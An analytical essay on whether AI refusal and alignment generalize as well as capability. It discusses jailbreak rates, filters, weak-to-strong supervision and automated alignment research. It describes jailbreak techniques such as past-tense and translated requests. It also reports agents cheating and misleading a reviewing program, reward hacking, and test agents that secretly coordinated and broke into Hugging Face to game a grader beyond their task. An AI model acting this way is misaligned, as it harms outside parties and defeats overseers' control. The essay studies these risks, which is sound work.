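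Attacks succeeded less often when the target was more capable than the attacker. As their measure of capability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both as fractions, the capability gap is:

d = ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) − ln(t ÷ (1 − t))

The logarithms stretch the differences near the top of the scale, where gaining another percentage point is harder. For the typical target, the estimated attack success rate is:

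success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.73d − 0.79))

Suppose both models score 50 percent. Then d is 0, and the formula predicts that attacks will succeed about 31 percent of the time. If the target improves to 80 percent while the attacker stays the same, the predicted success rate falls to about 4 percent. If instead the attacker scores 80 percent and the target 50, it rises to about 83 percent.

The researchers conclude that human attackers will probably become less effective as models surpass them. But attackers can use better models too. Two equally capable models have a gap of 0 whether both score 50 percent or both score 90 percent, so the formula gives 31 percent in either case. A model that stays in use for years becomes easier to attack as stronger open models appear.

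The study can't show that capability itself caused the resistance, because newer models have usually also had better safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict, and the researchers suspect heavy safety tuning was the reason. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. The results also cover only resistance to an attacker that keeps trying new arguments, so a model that is very hard to persuade could still fail to refuse a plain harmful request in Yoruba.

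AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found a much weaker relationship between capability and resistance to attacks. It compared models' scores on a benchmark of difficult questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), whereas Panfilov and colleagues found 83 percent after leaving out the four Llama models.

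Differences between the attackers may explain part of this difference. The strongest attacking model in the 2025 study was weaker than many recent targets. AISI's competition included human attackers, whom the models may not yet have surpassed. Davies, of AISI, recalls that some people expected smarter models to resist jailbreaks because they would understand the situation better. He saw resistance improve slightly with capability, but much more where companies had invested in defenses.

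AISI's best-known example of such gains compares two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system, using a publicly known attack. They needed more than seven hours for the later one and had to develop a new attack. The UK government presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The comparison covers only two systems and only requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. AISI also found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

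The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model is also an unstable measure of its defenses, because attackers' tools improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes Davies's team using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. The team also needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. A similar number of hours in 2025 and 2026 could mean that defenses did not improve, or that defenses and attacks both did.

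OpenAI's test results are better evidence of a change in a model itself. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques and lists it separately from its filters. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, so the improvement does not seem to come from refusing more of everything.

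These results come from OpenAI's own tests and could reflect Astra's familiarity with the attacks. OpenAI checks whether Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks, which are better evidence about generalization, but the 91.5 percent figure doesn't measure how Astra did on attacks unlike any in its training.

Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks grew at the same time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an AISI test in which models had to take over part of a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond, so the test measured ability under favorable conditions.

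Refusals therefore improved during a large gain in ability, which counts against the simple worry that safety behavior gets worse whenever a model becomes more capable. This improvement is weak evidence against Soares's sharp left turn, because he expected measures of alignment to improve before it. A lower failure rate also doesn't guarantee less harm, because a successful jailbreak of Astra gives the attacker help from a model that can do much more than its predecessor.

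Progress on the gap between languages has also been uneven. In translation tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B had almost no gap, but Olmo 3.1 32B still had a clear one.

Jailbreaks are still hard to compare across companies and years. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, has proposed a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is and how easily attackers can find and use it. The scale is still a draft. It also rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, so the same rating could mean something different in 2026 than in 2028. The scale is therefore more useful for deciding what to fix first than for tracking whether refusal generalizes better over time.

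### How much of the improvement comes from filters?

Many of the largest gains were measured on whole products, including the filters around their models. AISI attributes the gains to better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of new jailbreaks, and its tests target all of these together. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI access to prototypes of its safeguards and to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also turned off some protections so that testers could examine others separately.

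A longer time to jailbreak is evidence about alignment only if the model's own refusals caused it, because a filter can also delay a jailbreak by blocking harmful answers that the model has already written.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a product's resistance to jailbreaks can differ from its model's. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the product, yet the model refused only 59 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different attacks and FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a field. But filters probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened the protections around the model for GPT-5.6 and invested further in the model itself for Astra.

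Some of the new protections are activation classifiers, which check a model's internal activations for signs of misuse. They could also help explain why refusals fail. If a classifier detects a harmful request that the model was about to answer, information about the harm was present inside the model but didn't lead to a refusal. Researchers found this in Qwen for many requests in Hindi. The classifier can block the answer, but it doesn't fix the model's failure to act on that information.

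Filters can also have coverage gaps. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models, OpenAI's filters blocked an average of 78 percent of direct harmful requests but only 27 percent of past-tense ones, a relative drop of about 65 percent. AISI warns of a similar problem when an attacker and a capable model communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. Wei and colleagues wanted safety-capability parity to prevent this mismatch between a model and its safeguards.

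A filter therefore has to generalize too, although this may be easier because it can examine the answer as well as the request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think harmful answers should be easier to catch than every possible wording of a harmful question. Filters also depend on the developer controlling the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't fix copies it doesn't host.

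### What does a successful patch show?

The past-tense repair is good evidence that refusal training can extend to a new kind of input. It took 394 examples and worked on harmful requests that weren't in the training data. Teaching a model to understand a language it barely knows would normally take far more data. This difference fits an idea Kumar listed in 2022, that an aligned model may need only a pointer to knowledge it already has. If a model understands a harmful request and its developers know that it fails to refuse, they can sometimes teach it to refuse with few examples.

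The usual reply is that success after years of repair is different from generalization by default, a distinction Andréoletti also makes. Past-tense requests first tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo would refuse in a form that its safety training had apparently missed. Once the model had been trained on hundreds of examples in that form, the same requests tested whether it had learned from them, so success then doesn't change the earlier result.

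This reply is right about the broader claim. People who believe that capabilities generalize further than alignment and people who reject that claim should both expect direct training on past-tense requests to work, so its success should barely change either group's confidence. That success would count against the view that models cannot be trained to refuse new forms of request at all, but few people hold that view.

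The two should disagree more about forms that developers haven't patched, where the evidence is mixed. English examples greatly reduced Gemma's harmful answers in other languages, which supports doubts about the broader claim. Qwen3 improved on one test but little or not at all on the other. R2D2 was trained against machine-generated strings but was still very vulnerable to a change of tense. How well a patch generalizes seems to depend on the model and on how closely the new input resembles the old one, but too few studies have measured this to establish what is typical.

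Developers patch weak abilities as well as weak refusals. If a model does badly at a programming language, they can train it on more examples, and its later success then depends on targeted training, just as a patched refusal does. Comparing a heavily trained ability with a lightly trained refusal therefore exaggerates the difference in how they generalize, while comparing it with a heavily patched refusal could hide a difference. A fair test would leave the same kinds of input out of both the ability training and the refusal training.

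A company could run such a test before each release by keeping a few languages, encodings and ways of phrasing requests out of its safety training. It would measure refusals and ordinary ability on those inputs, then add the missing examples before releasing the model. If refusal on the untrained inputs improved relative to ability from one generation to the next, alignment in the behavioral sense would be generalizing better. If it improved only on the inputs that developers had patched, the company would have no reason to expect better behavior on the next unfamiliar input.

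Developers also have to notice a failure before they can patch it. Failures to refuse are easy to notice and retest, since a person can usually read a harmful answer, recognize that the model should have declined, and send the request again to check the fix. Successful patches are therefore weak evidence that developers can fix failures that nobody can see or repeat.

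## Would the same failure carry over to domains beyond human ability?

AI systems may soon do work that no person can fully check. Soares's warning is mainly about such systems, but the measurements of refusal all concern requests that people can read and judge. The more alike failures are in the two settings, the more those measurements bear on his warning.

Suppose a company asks an AI that knows more biology than any person to design a bacterium that protects wheat from a fungus. The AI has learned to produce designs that reviewers approve, and this design has a flaw that will kill other crops ten years later. The table compares this failure with that of a model that refuses a harmful request in English but then answers it in Swahili.

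| | Coverage gap | Failure beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|
| Can people label the right answer? | Yes. A harmful request calls for a refusal in any language. | Often not. Judging the design may take as much knowledge as making it. |
| Can people see the failure? | Yes. Anyone who reads the answer can tell that the model didn't decline. | Perhaps only after the harm, or never. |
| Can developers repeat and fix it? | Usually. They can send the request again and add training examples. | Not if the first failure does lasting damage. |
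| What causes it? | Refusal training that reaches too few kinds of input. | Possibly the system's own reasons to get around a limit. |

Every fix for refusal failures so far has relied on labels known to be correct. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired past-tense requests with refusals, they knew that refusing was right. The people reviewing the bacterium designs don't know which are safe, so they would approve the ones that look safe. Adding examples is the usual remedy for a coverage gap, but training on more of these approvals could make the failure worse by teaching the system to make dangerous designs look safer.

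Some work beyond human ability, such as a formal proof, is still easy to check. People who can't design a vaccine can still test one by counting how many patients fall ill. Checking is hardest when nobody can judge the work directly and its effects take a long time to appear.

### Missing coverage and a system's own incentives

Soares expects a capable system to drop constraints, such as a trained habit of accepting shutdown, because they get in the way of its goals. He expects a system that reasons well to discard such a habit much like people discarded old mistakes in arithmetic as they worked out how arithmetic behaves.

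On Soares's account, a patched system would still have a reason to get around the limit, so it would look for a way around the patch too. By contrast, when Qwen answers a harmful request in Hindi, it has no goal that answering would serve, and it doesn't resist when researchers add examples of refusals.

In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, which Soares repeats, an AI has to place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability. If the AI makes the strawberries and not something else, people can evidently direct it, and if it then stops, it probably accepts limits. Refusing a chat request also involves accepting a limit, but the model doesn't have to give up anything it was trying to achieve.

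If Soares is right, jailbreak statistics could understate the danger, because they mostly measure constraints that the model has no reason of its own to break. They could also be unrelated to the danger. A model that refuses every harmful request in every language could still resist shutdown once it had a reason to, and a model with many gaps in its refusal training might never develop such a reason.

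Greater ability could also make a system better behaved. Some jailbreaks work because the model believes a false story, and some translated requests succeed because it can't tell what the user is asking for. A model that was harder to fool and understood Amharic well would fail less often in both ways. *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?*, an undated draft essay, suggests that resisting every disturbance except a good argument takes about the same level of ability as updating one's beliefs well. If so, robustness might come with general competence.

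The draft mainly raises the opposite concern, that present models may be friendly partly because they generalize poorly. They need long training to learn each skill reliably. A model that thought more coherently about itself might react differently to alignment training, for instance by pretending to go along with it. The draft proposes giving the same alignment training to models that generalize to different degrees and comparing the effects, but it reports no results.

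Better understanding can help only where misunderstanding caused the failure. It would probably improve Qwen's refusals more in Amharic than in Hindi, because in Hindi the model's activations already separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model?

Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise a system far above their own level, so they imitate the situation with two models. Burns and colleagues introduced this approach, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels examples, making some mistakes. A stronger model stands in for the superhuman system and trains on those labels. The aim, according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one and approach the performance it would have reached with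 correct labels.

A student that does this has picked up what the teacher was trying to convey without copying all of its mistakes. Alignment would have to generalize in the same way from imperfect human feedback. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student trained on weak labels − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

For example, a teacher might answer 60 percent of questions correctly, and a student trained on correct labels might answer 80 percent. If the student gets 75 percent when trained on the teacher's labels instead, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that performed no better than its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

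*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points out that the method usually assumes the strong model already represents the task well, so the teacher only has to draw out that knowledge. This resembles Kumar's idea that alignment may need only a pointer to existing knowledge. The assumption is plausible for moral questions that people have written about for centuries, but less so for the long-term effects of a new bacterium, which nobody has described.

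*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a student model with 7 billion parameters improved much more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. This is discouraging, since the gap between AI systems and their human supervisors would widen as the systems improved. More encouragingly, the study also found that larger students made better use of a weak teacher's preferences. If AI improves while its supervisors stay the same, both effects will grow, and these experiments don't show which would be stronger.

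*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* trained a student model on several weak teachers and let it learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. A capable system might similarly learn to sort good human advice from bad, but that would not protect it from a mistake that all its teachers share.

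*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) concedes a significant gap between its simulations and the real problem. One difference is that calculating the PGR requires correct labels. The researchers have these labels and withhold them from the student, but nobody would have them for a task beyond human ability.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong training methods. Anthropic reports that two of its human researchers first spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small Qwen models. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit attempts to an evaluation server, so they were improving a score that depended on correct answers, which limits what the result shows about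 domains beyond human ability. According to The Decoder, the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.

### What can automated alignment researchers fix?

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on the more practical task of developing training methods that fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks.

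For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not train the model to imitate a stronger one. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests, and then the agent tried again. The jailbreak tests covered three types of attack, so a method had to work against all of them.

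The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 percent. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following.

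Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method improved behavior on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated multi-turn conversations to draw out bad behavior. But when agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalize. These results are good evidence that training against a varied set of failures can improve behavior on related ones.

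The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts.

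In one part of the study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent in the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. That gap is far smaller than the one that would separate people from a superhuman system.

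The larger limitation is that every failure in the study already had a name and a test, which is why the paper's title includes "well-characterized". The title of its blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification and so overstates the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could not work on a failure too new or too rare to have a test. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

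They also raise a concern that resembles the broader claim. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. This difference in research speed could arise even if alignment generalized well once developers had achieved it.

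Monitoring confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from their results, and they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

The cheating was easy to define because the rules were clear, but much alignment research has no such rules. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents, even without trying to deceive anyone, could produce research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. Like these developers, the bacterium's reviewers can approve only what looks right to them.

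### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and no attacker had jailbroken them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. Its instructions made clear that each agent should attack only its assigned program, using one particular flaw.

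*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built the research model to misbehave.

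Many of the agents had tasks they probably could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to get a passing grade. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the code that counts as proof of success, but they expected the grader to also read the record of their work and reject a code obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the grader worked. Much of their effort went into defeating a check that did not exist.

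Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 21 as interested in helping other agents or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences a model.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One of them noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. A third blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would be manipulative. But more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Only a few considered alerting a person, and none did.

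### Does the attack support the broader claim?

The incident fits the broader claim better than any jailbreak does, because a jailbroken model does what its user wants, whereas these agents acted against the instructions of the people who set them to work. The agents also wrote that they were breaking a limit, so researchers don't have to infer this from their activations.

The models' abilities also carried over to an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI says that the message board took them outside the conditions in which they usually learn to cooperate. They still divided up work, agreed on rules for shared equipment and created a system for signing messages, but their respect for the limits of the task carried over much less well.

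One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot". A reader proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. This explanation is compatible with Soares's argument, which also requires only a system that persistently pursues something and is hindered by its constraints.

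The agents showed less of the drive for survival that Soares emphasizes. Several ran experiments likely to end their own attempts because the results would help the others. One reasoned that it had little chance of success anyway, so the sacrifice was rational. Agents that will give up their own runs for a shared aim may be easier to switch off individually but could be harder to control as a group.

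Reward hacking accounts for much of the behavior. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside their tasks. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. Another took administrator rights on its machine to give a post the date its instructions required. Both earned a reward. Such probing and serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents both became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The independent investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so these findings come from OpenAI's own review.

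This makes the attack different from the CoinRun experiment, in which the training reward was correct in every level. OpenAI's agents had received rewards for breaking limits and went on to break more. The incident is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that good training fails to carry over. It is better evidence that bad habits can carry over, as they did in the experiments on insecure code.

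But reward hacking is also one way developers could lose control of a capable system. OpenAI says it patched the vast majority of the hacks it noticed, but some still got through. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) discusses an Anthropic study in which reducing reward hacking also reduced deception and sabotage. If cheating on tasks makes worse behavior more likely, a few missed hacks could have large effects.

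Faulty test design contributed as well. OpenAI gave the agents unsolvable tasks, let some of them work for days and connected them to a shared service they could misuse. It had also turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell by more than 99 percent when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. The tendency evidently depends heavily on context, as refusal does. The drop is less reassuring than it looks, because the original instructions had also told the agents which flaw to use. Customers will sometimes give agents impossible tasks, too.

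The attack is also relevant to whether a group of well-behaved models will behave well together. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* describes an espionage campaign in which people split an operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and gave them to Claude. The essay expresses the hope that an AI coordinating such an operation would behave better, because it would have to see the whole plan. In July, some agents coordinated hundreds of others and saw much more of the plan than most agents did, yet they kept handing out assignments.

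In some respects the failure resembled a coverage gap. People could easily judge that the attack was wrong, and OpenAI has since built a test that measures the same tendency. The incident therefore provides little evidence about work that people can't judge. But its cause was closer to the one Soares describes, because the agents were pursuing a goal and the limits were an obstacle to it.

It was also harder to detect than a coverage gap, although the agents had written down what they were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI detected the activity behind the July attack on Hugging Face on July 19, six days after the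 attack ended.

Even afterward, people could not read all the evidence in the time available. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators found no sign that the reviewing agents had lied but could not rule it out. With enough context, a person could have understood most of the individual messages, but there were so many that the investigators had to rely on a model they had good reason to distrust.
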